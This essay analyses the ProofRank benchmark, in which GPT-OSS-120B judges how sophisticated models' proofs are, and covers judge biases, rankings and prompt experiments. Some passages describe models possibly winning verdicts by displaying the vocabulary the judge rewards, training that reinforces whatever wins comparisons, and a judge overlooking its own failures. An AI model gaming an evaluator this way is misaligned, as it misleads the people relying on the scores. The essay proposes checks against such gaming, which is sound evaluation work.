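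Researchers noticed early on that a wrong proof can have strengths. Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, asked people ranging from undergraduates to professors to prove theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. The participants rated each reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The two ratings usually rose together, but one GPT-4 reply scored 2 for correctness because it had several critical errors, and 4 for helpfulness because it had the structure of a correct proof and named the right theorem. Other replies were completely correct but not very helpful, sometimes because they were too long.

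Those models are now far out of date, but the first reply shows why sophistication is an unreliable guide to correctness. ProofRank's judge assesses a proof's structure and the theorem it uses, and a proof that fails can still have both.

The closest existing evidence on a single model's proofs is that asking models for harder proofs lowered their accuracy by a median of only 1.1 percentage points. A more direct test would compare right and wrong attempts by the same model at the same problem. Petrov and colleagues may already have suitable data, because their measure of diversity uses four solutions from each model to each of 119 problems. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 1.55 correct attempts out of four, so many problems should have both successes and failures. If the judge usually found the correct attempt more sophisticated, that would be evidence that sophistication helps identify correct proofs,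 not just the models that write them.

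## Biases in pairwise judging

The correctness filter keeps most failed proofs out of the comparison, but features of a correct proof unrelated to its ideas, such as its length or its place in the prompt, can still consistently sway the judge. Even a modest bias of this kind could matter because the cognitive simplicity ratings are so close together. GPT-OSS-120B's rating of 1098 puts its solutions among the most sophisticated, while the other 12 models average about 1208. At that gap, the judge would rank GPT-OSS-120B's solution as the more sophisticated one in only 57% of comparisons with an average rival. A bias that changed seven verdicts in every hundred could therefore move a model from the middle of the ranking almost to one end.

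### Position

The usual test for position bias is to show the judge the same pair twice, with the order swapped. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on 15 judges, with more than 150,000 evaluations in total. On general chatbot questions, GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders 82% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, did so 57% of the time on those questions and 23% on software-development tasks. The most capable judges almost always repeated their verdict when the order stayed the same, so chance doesn't explain most of the changes when the order was swapped.

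The direction of the bias depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on the chatbot questions but favoured the second answer on the software tasks. Answer length made little difference, but judges were most easily swayed by position when the two answers were about equally good. ProofRank probably contains many such pairs, because both solutions are correct and often use similar methods.

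In a more recent audit, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including ProofRank's judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on chatbot answers. The answer in GPT-OSS-120B's favoured position won 53.7% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the worst judge, Qwen 3 8B. If one model always had GPT-OSS-120B's favoured position, a bias of that size would give it an advantage of about 59 points on ProofRank's scale, a quarter of the range for cognitive simplicity.

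ProofRank randomises the order of the solutions and fits a position effect, which prevents position bias from favouring a particular model. But a single average effect can't describe a judge that favours the first solution in geometry and the second in number theory, because the two tendencies cancel out. Random order still stops such a judge from favouring one model, but it doesn't remove the noise. When position decides a verdict, each model wins half the time regardless of what it wrote, which brings the models' ratings closer together.

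The amount of noise depends on the judge and the task. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the order changed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on chatbot questions and 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. If position decided 17% of ProofRank's verdicts, a true preference of 68% would appear as 65%. Small models can be much noisier. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the order changed 25% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts and 76% of Llama 3 8B's.

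Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in the audit but also the most repeatable verdicts, because it kept picking the proof in the same position. A better check is to swap the order and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, as Shi and colleagues did. That would double ProofRank's 29,796 possible comparisons, though a few hundred swapped pairs would be enough to measure the effect. Petrov and colleagues don't report such a test or the size of the position effect they estimated.

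### Length

Length could bias a judgment of sophistication in either direction. A long solution may seem to combine more ideas than it does, and a short one may seem trivial or ingenious. ProofRank uses a prompt that instructs the judge to ignore length and, in particular, not to treat brevity as simplicity.

In one of the first studies of model judges, Zheng and colleagues (2023) defined verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate, and tested for it by padding 23 answers with repetitive lists. The bias now seems weaker, at least by one measure. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was 0.0024 for GPT-OSS-120B and below 0.011 for all 21 judges. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so these figures show no detectable relationship.

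That doesn't quite rule out a length bias. If the longer answers in the set were slightly better on average, a fair judge would have preferred them slightly more often. Norman and colleagues also caution that they used only one set of instructions.

Changing the length of an answer tests length bias more directly. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with Shi and colleagues' paper, compared answers with expanded versions of them. Three of its five judges preferred the longer versions, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. A Claude model leaned towards the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually correctly preferred the longer one. Length bias therefore depends on the judge, and none of these results concerns sophistication.

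ProofRank's ratings provide some indirect evidence about whether wordiness affects sophistication ratings. Across the 13 main models, the rank correlation between conciseness and cognitive simplicity is 0.28, so models with more concise solutions tend to be rated as having slightly simpler ideas. (This and later correlations between ProofRank ratings are calculated from the published figures.) With so few models, the approximate 95% range is −0.32 to +0.72. The correlation also depends heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose solutions are by far the least concise, and falls to 0.04 without them. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B are among the five most concise models, yet their solutions are rated almost as sophisticated as Gemini 3.7 Flash's, so solutions don't have to be wordy to be rated sophisticated.

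However, ProofRank measures conciseness by how much a solution can be shortened, not by its length. GPT-OSS-120B shortens each solution as far as it can without changing the argument, and the measure is the ratio of the original word count to the new one. A 2,000-word solution with nothing to cut counts as more concise than a 300-word solution that could lose half its text. Petrov and colleagues also tried raw word count as a measure of verbosity, but it matched their annotators' verdicts only 42.3% of the time. The weak correlation is therefore some reassurance that padding doesn't bias the judge, but little evidence about whether length does.

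The shortened solutions could provide a much better test of length bias. A separate check found 94.1% of them fully equivalent to the originals, so the judge should nearly always call a tie between a solution and its shortened version. If it regularly called the longer version more sophisticated, it would be favoring length, because the ideas are the same.

### Self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own answers, but they had too little data to tell. Later evidence is stronger, and some of it concerns ProofRank's judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks where a computer can determine the right verdict, such as whether a program passes a test. Looking only at outputs that failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own output with how often it wrongly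 passed output from unrelated models.

| Task | How many times likelier GPT-OSS-120B was to overlook its own failures | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 5.97 | 4.91 to 7.18 |
| Following explicit instructions | 1.30 | 0.81 to 1.85 |
| Answering medical questions | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The medical result is less certain because those questions had no objective verdicts. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges instead, and GPT-OSS-120B was one of the five.

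The same judge can therefore be strongly biased on one task and apparently fair on another. The programming result may be because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program might misunderstand it in the same way when checking one. The same effect with proofs would make ProofRank's correctness filter pass too many incorrect proofs from GPT-OSS-120B, but it wouldn't necessarily affect verdicts on sophistication.

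Self-preference was significantly worse in pairwise comparison than when judges assessed each output separately. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can more easily recognise and favour its own output when it sees another model's output beside it. Pairwise comparison matched ProofRank's annotators much better than scoring did, but it may also make the ranking more prone to this bias. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent a judge from recognising a familiar style.

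It is also unclear which way favouritism would push a sophistication verdict, because neither end of the scale is better. In the programming test, by contrast, a biased judge overrates its own work. If GPT-OSS-120B treats ingenuity as a merit, it might call its own solutions more sophisticated, which would lower their cognitive simplicity rating. If it treats its own way of reasoning as natural, it might call them simpler, which would raise the rating.

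Its low rating of 1098 fits the idea that it treats ingenuity as a merit, but this isn't strong evidence, because Kimi K2.5, from a different company, has the same rating. The other two OpenAI models are towards the simple end, with GPT-5.4 rated highest and GPT-5.6 Sol fourth. If the judge favours models from its own company, it doesn't seem to shift all their ratings in the same direction.

If GPT-OSS-120B, the judge, favors its own solutions, the bias would mostly distort its own place in the ranking. Every other model faces it in only one of 12 pairings, and the bias would affect them all in much the same way. A preference for solutions that resemble the judge's own could distort the ranking more, because some models' solutions would resemble them more closely than others do.

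Petrov and colleagues say that their design accounts for self-preference, but a single model, whose own proofs are among those compared, makes every judgment of sophistication. They tested the conciseness measure with a second model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and the ranking hardly changed. The same check would be more useful for sophistication, where the result depends more on the judge. A panel of judges would also help, though Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

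### Authority

Authority bias means giving a claim extra credit because it refers to a respected source. Ye, Wang and colleagues' *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for this and 11 other judge biases by altering answers and seeing how the verdicts change. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured the effects of authority on nine datasets and found them smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on most of the others.

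In a proof, the authority is usually a theorem. Suppose a solution needs the fact that the average of two squares is at least the square of the average:

(a² + b²)/2 ≥ ((a + b)/2)²

One solver subtracts the right side from the left and gets (a − b)²/4, which can't be negative. Another cites Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about functions whose graphs curve upwards. The theorem's name makes the second proof sound more impressive, but both proofs take one line and neither requires an unusual idea.

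ProofRank's prompt gives the judge mixed guidance on such cases. It lists Jensen's inequality as a specialised tool only when a solution uses it "in a nontrivial way", so the judge shouldn't give much credit for it here. But the prompt also permits credit for a deep theorem cited without explanation. Some of what looks like authority bias may therefore be the judge following its instructions. The clearer error is to give credit for a theorem that the proof doesn't use, for example when the solver mentions it and then proves the result another way.

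ProofRank addresses this problem only where a model summarises solutions so that it can group them by method. The instructions for that step say that a theorem the proof names but doesn't use can't count as the main method. The sophistication prompt has no equivalent rule.

ProofRank also uses GPT-OSS-120B to check whether solutions follow a technique that the user requested, and Petrov and colleagues reviewed 100 of those verdicts. In nine, the model misjudged how much the technique mattered. The solver had either abandoned the technique after reaching a dead end and finished another way, or used it only for a minor step. Judging sophistication is a different task, but it also requires distinguishing the tools a proof depends on from those it only mentions.

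Ye and colleagues' approach would work here too. A researcher could replace "by Jensen's inequality" with the one-line calculation, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how often the judge's verdict changes.

### Spill-over between qualities

A halo effect occurs when an opinion about one quality influences an opinion about another. ProofRank's judge might rate a proof's ideas as sophisticated because the proof contains a page of laborious algebra. To try to prevent this, ProofRank has the judge assess sophistication and computation in separate requests, each with instructions to ignore the other quality.

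The ratings still move together to some extent:

| ProofRank ratings compared | Rank correlation over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Cognitive simplicity and computational ease | 0.55 |
| Conciseness and computational ease | 0.58 |
| Conciseness and cognitive simplicity | 0.28 |

The correlation of 0.55 (approximate 95% range 0 to 0.84) means that models whose solutions need less calculation also tend to use simpler ideas. A halo effect, where one verdict influences another, could produce this correlation. So could a real difference between models, since some may be better at finding a short and familiar route to the answer. Conciseness correlates just as strongly with computational ease, even though it is measured by word count rather than pairwise verdicts, so a correlation of this size can arise without a halo effect.

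Much of the correlation also comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which have the highest accuracy and are rated highly on both qualities. Among the other ten models, the correlation is only about 0.15. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the third-highest rating for cognitive simplicity but the third-lowest for computational ease, so the judge can evidently rate a solution's ideas as simple even when its calculations are heavy. A strong halo effect would make that combination unlikely.

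A weaker halo effect could still matter, because the models differ much more in computation than in sophistication. According to the ratings, the judge would find DeepSeek-V4-Pro's solution lighter in computation than GLM-5's 88% of the time, and simpler in its ideas 58% of the time. A halo effect could account for the entire difference in sophistication. If the two models' ideas were equally sophisticated, and the judge copied its computation verdict in one comparison out of five and chose at random in the rest, it would still find DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ideas simpler about 58% of the time (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.5).

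The human annotations give one reason to doubt that halos are common, at least among people. On the rook problem, both annotators called Step-3.5-Flash's solution more verbose but also more elegant and less complex. Petrov and colleagues take this as a sign that opinions about wordiness didn't affect the other verdicts. But the verdicts on complexity and computation both went against Gemini 3 Flash, so a halo between those two qualities is still possible.

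Taken together, the annotations could better settle the question. If the judge's verdicts on sophistication and computation agreed much more often than the annotators' verdicts did on the same pairs, a halo effect would be the likely reason. Petrov and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Differences too small to matter

A judge can also be oversensitive, choosing one solution over another when people see no real difference. The clearest example in ProofRank is a problem about an 11-sided polygon, where the judge called Qwen3.5's solution more computationally demanding than GPT-5.4's but both annotators called a tie. In the problem, lines from corner A₁ to the other corners, A₂ to A₁₁, divide the polygon into nine triangles, each with area 1 and an angle at A₁ whose cosine is 12/13. The perimeter is 20, and the task is to find the combined length of the two sides that meet at A₁.

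Both models solved it in the same way. The sine of each angle is 5/13, so the area formula shows that the distances from A₁ to any two neighbouring corners have a product of 26/5. The distances must therefore alternate between two values, a and b. By the law of cosines, the nine sides that don't touch A₁ all have the same length s. If S = a + b, then:

s² = S² − 20 and S + 9s = 20

Eliminating s gives 4S² + 2S − 101 = 0, so S = (9√5 − 1)/4.

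The annotators also called a tie on conceptual complexity, but Petrov and colleagues don't report the judge's verdict on sophistication for this pair. The judge chose a side on computation even though that prompt allows a tie whenever reasonable readers might disagree about which solution is heavier. The sophistication prompt allows ties only under listed conditions, so oversensitivity could be at least as common in sophistication judgments.

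Other judges behave similarly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two small OpenAI models compare the same chatbot answers 50 times, in varying order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, and on one reasoning question 56% did. Matching the 50-run result with 95% probability took a majority vote of about 11 runs. Because ProofRank has many problems and models, its individual verdicts don't all have to be this stable, provided the errors don't consistently favour the same models.

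### Which errors average out

Petrov and colleagues expect small errors like the one on the polygon problem to average out, but errors caused by a model's writing habits, such as numbering its steps, would keep recurring. Suppose a model is exactly as sophisticated as its rivals and takes part in 1,000 comparisons. In 100 of them, the two solutions are nearly identical and a fair judge would call a tie. If the judge picks a side at random in those 100, the model's rating will typically be off by about 8 points. If the judge always calls this model's version more sophisticated because of its layout, the model's score on cognitive simplicity falls from 50% to 45% and its rating falls by 80 points, a third of the distance between the highest and lowest models. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the random error would shrink to about 2.5 points, but the layout error would still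 be 80.

The judge's 85.3% agreement with the annotators doesn't rule out an error of this size. The judge still gets half credit when it picks a winner and the annotator called a tie, so turning 10% of a model's comparisons from ties into losses would lower the judge's agreement on that model's comparisons by only five points. The human study is too small to detect that reliably. It also can't reveal biases that the annotators share with the judge. One annotator may have found GLM-5's solution to the rook problem more complex because of its formal style, and a judge that made the same mistake would appear to be right.

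Random order turns most position bias into noise. Averaging can reduce that noise, but the models will still look more alike than they are. Biases involving length, layout or named theorems are harder to remove because a model's writing habits persist from one problem to the next. Having a single model rewrite every solution in the same plain style before judging could reduce these biases. ProofRank's shortened solutions, which it already uses to measure conciseness, come close to this, but a different model would need to write them. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the current ones and is also the judge, so it would be comparing solutions that were all partly in its own words.

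## What the rankings show and how prompts change them

The ratings below compare only correct, complete solutions, and a *higher* rating means *less* sophisticated proofs.

| Model | Cognitive simplicity | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1338 | 1313 to 1365 | 86.3% (±3.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1306 | 1281 to 1330 | 72.0% (±4.5) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1266 | 1235 to 1300 | 47.9% (±5.0) |
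| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1256 | 1232 to 1281 | 93.4% (±2.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1247 | 1217 to 1276 | 29.8% (±4.6) |
| Qwen3.5 | 1215 | 1184 to 1246 | 29.3% (±4.6) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1184 | 1153 to 1216 | 31.4% (±4.7) |
| GLM-5 | 1182 | 1153 to 1211 | 49.1% (±5.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1169 | 1141 to 1194 | 60.7% (±4.9) |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 1145 | 1112 to 1174 | 34.3% (±4.8) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1098 | 1067 to 1127 | 53.5% (±5.0) |
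| GPT-OSS-120B | 1098 | 1069 to 1127 | 41.1% (±4.9) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1096 | 1070 to 1124 | 71.2% (±4.5) |

GPT-5.4 writes the simplest correct proofs, though its 32-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is within the margin of error. Gemini 3.7 Flash writes the most sophisticated ones, level with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

Each rating has a margin of error of about 29 points either way, so the gap between two models has a margin of roughly √(29² + 29²), or 41 points. About 60 of the 78 pairs of models differ by more than that. But with a 41-point gap, the judge would find one model's solution simpler only about 53% of the time, so a difference can exceed the margin of error and still be too small to matter to someone choosing a model.

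Newer versions of a model don't always write more sophisticated proofs than older ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's proofs are much more sophisticated than Gemini 3 Flash's (by 151 points), and GPT-5.6 Sol's are more sophisticated than GPT-5.4's (by 82 points). DeepSeek-V4-Pro's appear slightly simpler than DeepSeek-V3.2's, though that gap is within the margin of error.

A simple proof can be unusual. Petrov and colleagues grouped the models' correct solutions and published human solutions by method. On average, 24% of a model's solutions used a method that didn't appear in the human set. The figure was 47% for GPT-5.4's geometry solutions, even though GPT-5.4 has the simplest ideas overall. In geometry, models often use coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. These methods may be uncommon among human solvers, but they can lead to routine algebra.

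### What the ranking leaves out

All the ratings describe default behaviour. The standard prompt asks for an accurate, thorough and clear proof, but doesn't ask for a simple or clever one. As Petrov and colleagues point out, a low rating doesn't mean a model can't write differently when asked.

The ranking also lacks the newest models. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give some evidence about two of them, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and about the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had the models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They then compared the results each proof cited with those cited in a standard English translation.

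About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human text. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". ProofRank's judge might rate such proofs low on tool specialisation, but Euclid's system has no advanced theorems to use instead, so the result may not hold for competition problems. Of the two newest models, GPT-6 Astra took a different route from the human proof in 161 cases and Fable 5.1 in 34.

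### Asking for easier or harder ideas

To test how much an instruction could change the ratings, Petrov and colleagues added one to the standard prompt and had the models solve the problems again. In the easier version, they told the models to "Prefer the most standard, well-known method for this type of problem" and to avoid "clever tricks, specialized theorems, and non-obvious reformulations" whenever a more elementary argument existed.

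In the harder version, models had to use a conceptually sophisticated approach, described as "a clever key idea, a specialized theorem, or a non-obvious reformulation", and avoid the most standard textbook method whenever a more ingenious correct argument existed. Both versions still required a correct and complete proof using only well-known results.

The experiment covered 11 models. It left out Grok 4.1 Fast, which was no longer supported, and Step-3.5-Flash, because most requests to it failed. The judge compared the new solutions with the original models' default solutions, whose ratings stayed fixed. In the table, a negative change in rating means *more* sophisticated proofs.

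| Model | Rating change, easier | Rating change, harder | Accuracy change, easier | Accuracy change, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +103 | −325 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +41 | −357 | +2.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +40 | −269 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +126 | −316 | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +103 | −368 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +113 | −262 | −5.1 | −4.9 |
| GLM-5 | +19 | −181 | −6.2 | +0.1 |
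| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +66 | −108 | −14.7 | −11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +50 | −176 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +73 | −150 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | +54 | −196 | +5.6 | +1.9 |
| **Median** | **+66** | **−262** | **−1.8** | **−1.1** |

Every model moved in the requested direction, although GLM-5's 19-point rise is within the error. The median shift under the harder prompt is larger than the 242-point range of the default ratings. With that prompt, nine of the 11 models ended up below 1096, Gemini 3.7 Flash's default rating. One of them was GPT-5.4, which has the simplest ideas by default but dropped to 982. A reader who wants sophisticated proofs therefore gains more by asking for them than by choosing the right model.

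The easier prompt changed the ratings only about a quarter as much, perhaps because models already use fairly standard methods by default. The two models with the simplest default proofs, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained about 40 points each, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 126.

Median accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points under the easier prompt and 1.1 under the harder one, and rerunning a model on 382 problems could easily produce changes of that size by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the most under both prompts, at 14.7 and 11.8 points. It also lost more than 11 points when asked for lighter computation, heavier computation or shorter proofs, so difficult ideas probably weren't the cause. For the other models, asking for brevity usually lowered accuracy more than asking for sophistication. The stronger of two requests for concise proofs lowered median accuracy by 10.9 points, because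 models left out important steps.

Petrov and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each added instruction, comparing only solutions written under that instruction. The easier prompt largely preserved the default order, with a rank correlation of 0.88 and 7 of the 55 pairs of models reversed. The harder prompt changed the order much more, with a correlation of 0.57 and 16 pairs reversed.

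They attribute the reordering to the narrow default range, where small changes can reorder the models. That explains part of it, since 12 of the 16 pairs that switched order were within 100 points of each other by default. But some changes are too large to be noise. GPT-5.4's proofs were 73 points simpler than DeepSeek-V3.2's by default, but 201 points more sophisticated when both models received the harder prompt. The range across the 11 models also grew from 243 points to 459, so the models differ more in how they respond to a request for sophistication than in how sophisticated their proofs are by default.

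### Harder ideas or harder-sounding ones

A lower rating doesn't prove that a model found a harder idea, because the request and the judge's instructions use similar language:

| Criterion | Judge's instructions | Harder request |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity | "clever construction", "viewpoint shift" | "a clever key idea", "a non-obvious reformulation" |
| Tool specialisation | "specialized lemmas, advanced theorems" | "a specialized theorem" |
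| Integration of ideas | "linking several distinct concepts/lemmas" | No equivalent |

The judge's instructions give "consider invariant" and "use generating function" as examples of phrases to cite as evidence. A model could therefore win a verdict by displaying the features the judge looks for.

In the border proof of the rook problem, each interior rook forces a different border cell to stay empty. A model asked for a harder proof might switch to GPT-5.4's "defect" argument, which uses a different idea. Or it might keep the same border argument and only make it sound more advanced, by writing that it will "construct an injection using the extremal principle". An injection here is a matching that never uses the same border cell twice, and the extremal principle means looking at the first or last rook in a line.

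Some evidence suggests that the models change their methods and not just their vocabulary. In ProofRank's adaptivity test, which asks for a correct solution by a specified technique, five of these 11 models succeeded more than half the time. Those five models' ratings fell by 269 to 368 points under the harder prompt. Of the other six, only Kimi K2.5's rating fell by more than 200. If the shift came only from vocabulary, the weaker models should have managed it too, since a phrase like "extremal principle" is easy to add. But the stronger models may be better at following any instruction, including one to sound sophisticated. The weaker models also mostly solve easier problems, which may offer fewer alternative methods.

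A two-stage check could separate real sophistication from the appearance of it. The first stage would compare each model's default and harder-prompt solutions to the same problem, both correct, to establish whether the argument had changed. ProofRank's method could do this because it groups solutions by their main structural move, regardless of wording and notation. A prompt from *SnapJudge* (2026) gives a finer measure by having a model score the similarity of two proofs from 1 (fundamentally different arguments) to 10 (the same argument presented differently).

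Another option is to compare the results each proof cites, as Li and colleagues did with Euclid. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared citations by the number of distinct citations across both proofs. If one proof uses theorems A, B and C and the other uses B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. In their study, repeated attempts by AI models had an average similarity of only about 0.68, so proofs vary even when nobody asks for a change. The check would therefore need pairs of default solutions as a baseline.

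The second stage would remove differences in style. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a prompt for rewriting a proof in a given style without changing its mathematical content, which was designed to test whether graders favour certain styles. Researchers could have a model other than the judge rewrite both solutions in the same plain style, then repeat the comparison. If the judge originally found the harder-prompt solution more sophisticated 66% of the time, a figure of 64% after rewriting would mean that nearly all of the preference came from the ideas, while 52% would mean that most of it came from the wording.

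In the reverse test, a model would rewrite default solutions in more impressive language without changing the argument. A judge that considered only the ideas should call nearly every rewrite a tie with its original. In both tests, people would need to check a sample of the rewrites, because the model might remove a theorem the proof needs or add a new idea.

### Judged quality as a training signal

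Display would be a bigger problem if developers trained models on the judge's verdicts, because training would reinforce whatever wins comparisons. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tested whether a model could learn more from problems it already solves every time, using judged quality as the training signal. Depth of method was among the judging criteria. Dekoninck and Vechev are also ProofRank authors.

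The team used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on two tasks, long sums of additions and subtractions and school word problems from GSM8K. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the team kept the problems where all eight were correct. They then ranked each set of solutions in several ways. In self-judging, the model compared its own solutions in pairs, and each solution's score was the share of its seven comparisons it won. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, judged them in the same way. A third ranking used no judge and ordered the solutions by how uncertain the model had been about each next piece of text while writing them, with the least uncertain first.

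The team trained the model on these rankings with two methods. Direct preference optimisation teaches the model to favour the top solution over the bottom one. The other method teaches it to imitate the top solution and also uses the order of all eight solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems the model solved on a single attempt. For the sums, the training problems were easier than the test problems.

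| Source of the ranking | Sums, all eight ranked | Word problems, top against bottom | Word problems, all eight ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 10.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| No ranking, imitation only | 14.6 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Random | Not reported | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| Self-judging | 18.8 | 69.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge | 19.7 | 75.5 | 70.3 |
| Low uncertainty, no judge | 22.4 | 71.2 | 70.5 |

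Quality rankings can therefore help, but rankings from a bad judge can lower accuracy. On the word problems, the small model's rankings had a slightly negative correlation with Qwen3-30B's (−0.20 on average), and training on the small model's full rankings cut accuracy by more than 12 points. The benefit also nearly disappeared when Hiss and colleagues started from an instruction-trained version of the model, whose accuracy on word problems went from 84.3% to 84.4% with Qwen3-30B as judge.

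This gives very little support for using sophistication as a training signal. The judging prompt for sums lists ten criteria, including accuracy, clarity, notation, efficiency and "Sophistication: The depth of the method used." A judge has almost no depth to assess in a sum, since the natural method is to work from left to right. In the prompt's worked example, the better solution wins because it is more direct and has a clearer layout.

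The prompts for word problems don't mention sophistication, yet training on Qwen3-30B's rankings raised accuracy on those problems by up to 7.7 points. The best result on sums came from ranking without a judge. The prompt that includes sophistication was meant for models without instruction training, so it applies most clearly to self-judging, which beat plain imitation on sums by 4.1 points. But the other nine criteria or the different training method could explain that gain, and Hiss and colleagues didn't test the judge without the sophistication criterion. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that judging sophistication contributed to the improvement.

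Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on problems with several known methods, using judging prompts that differ only in the sophistication criterion. They could then compare the two models' accuracy, and judge their proofs after rewriting them in the same plain style.

Other training signals, such as proof length, are harder to influence with wording. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a model to simplify Lean proofs. It cut the length of one system's proofs of 2025 IMO problems by an average of 49%. Length is easy to count, but it doesn't measure sophistication.

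*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) comes closer by giving extra weight to correct solutions that use an uncommon strategy. It groups a model's attempts at a problem by their high-level idea, so new wording alone shouldn't earn extra weight. But a rare strategy isn't necessarily sophisticated. If six of eight attempts succeed with a clever use of symmetry, one succeeds by expanding everything in coordinates, and one fails, the coordinate solution gets the extra weight.
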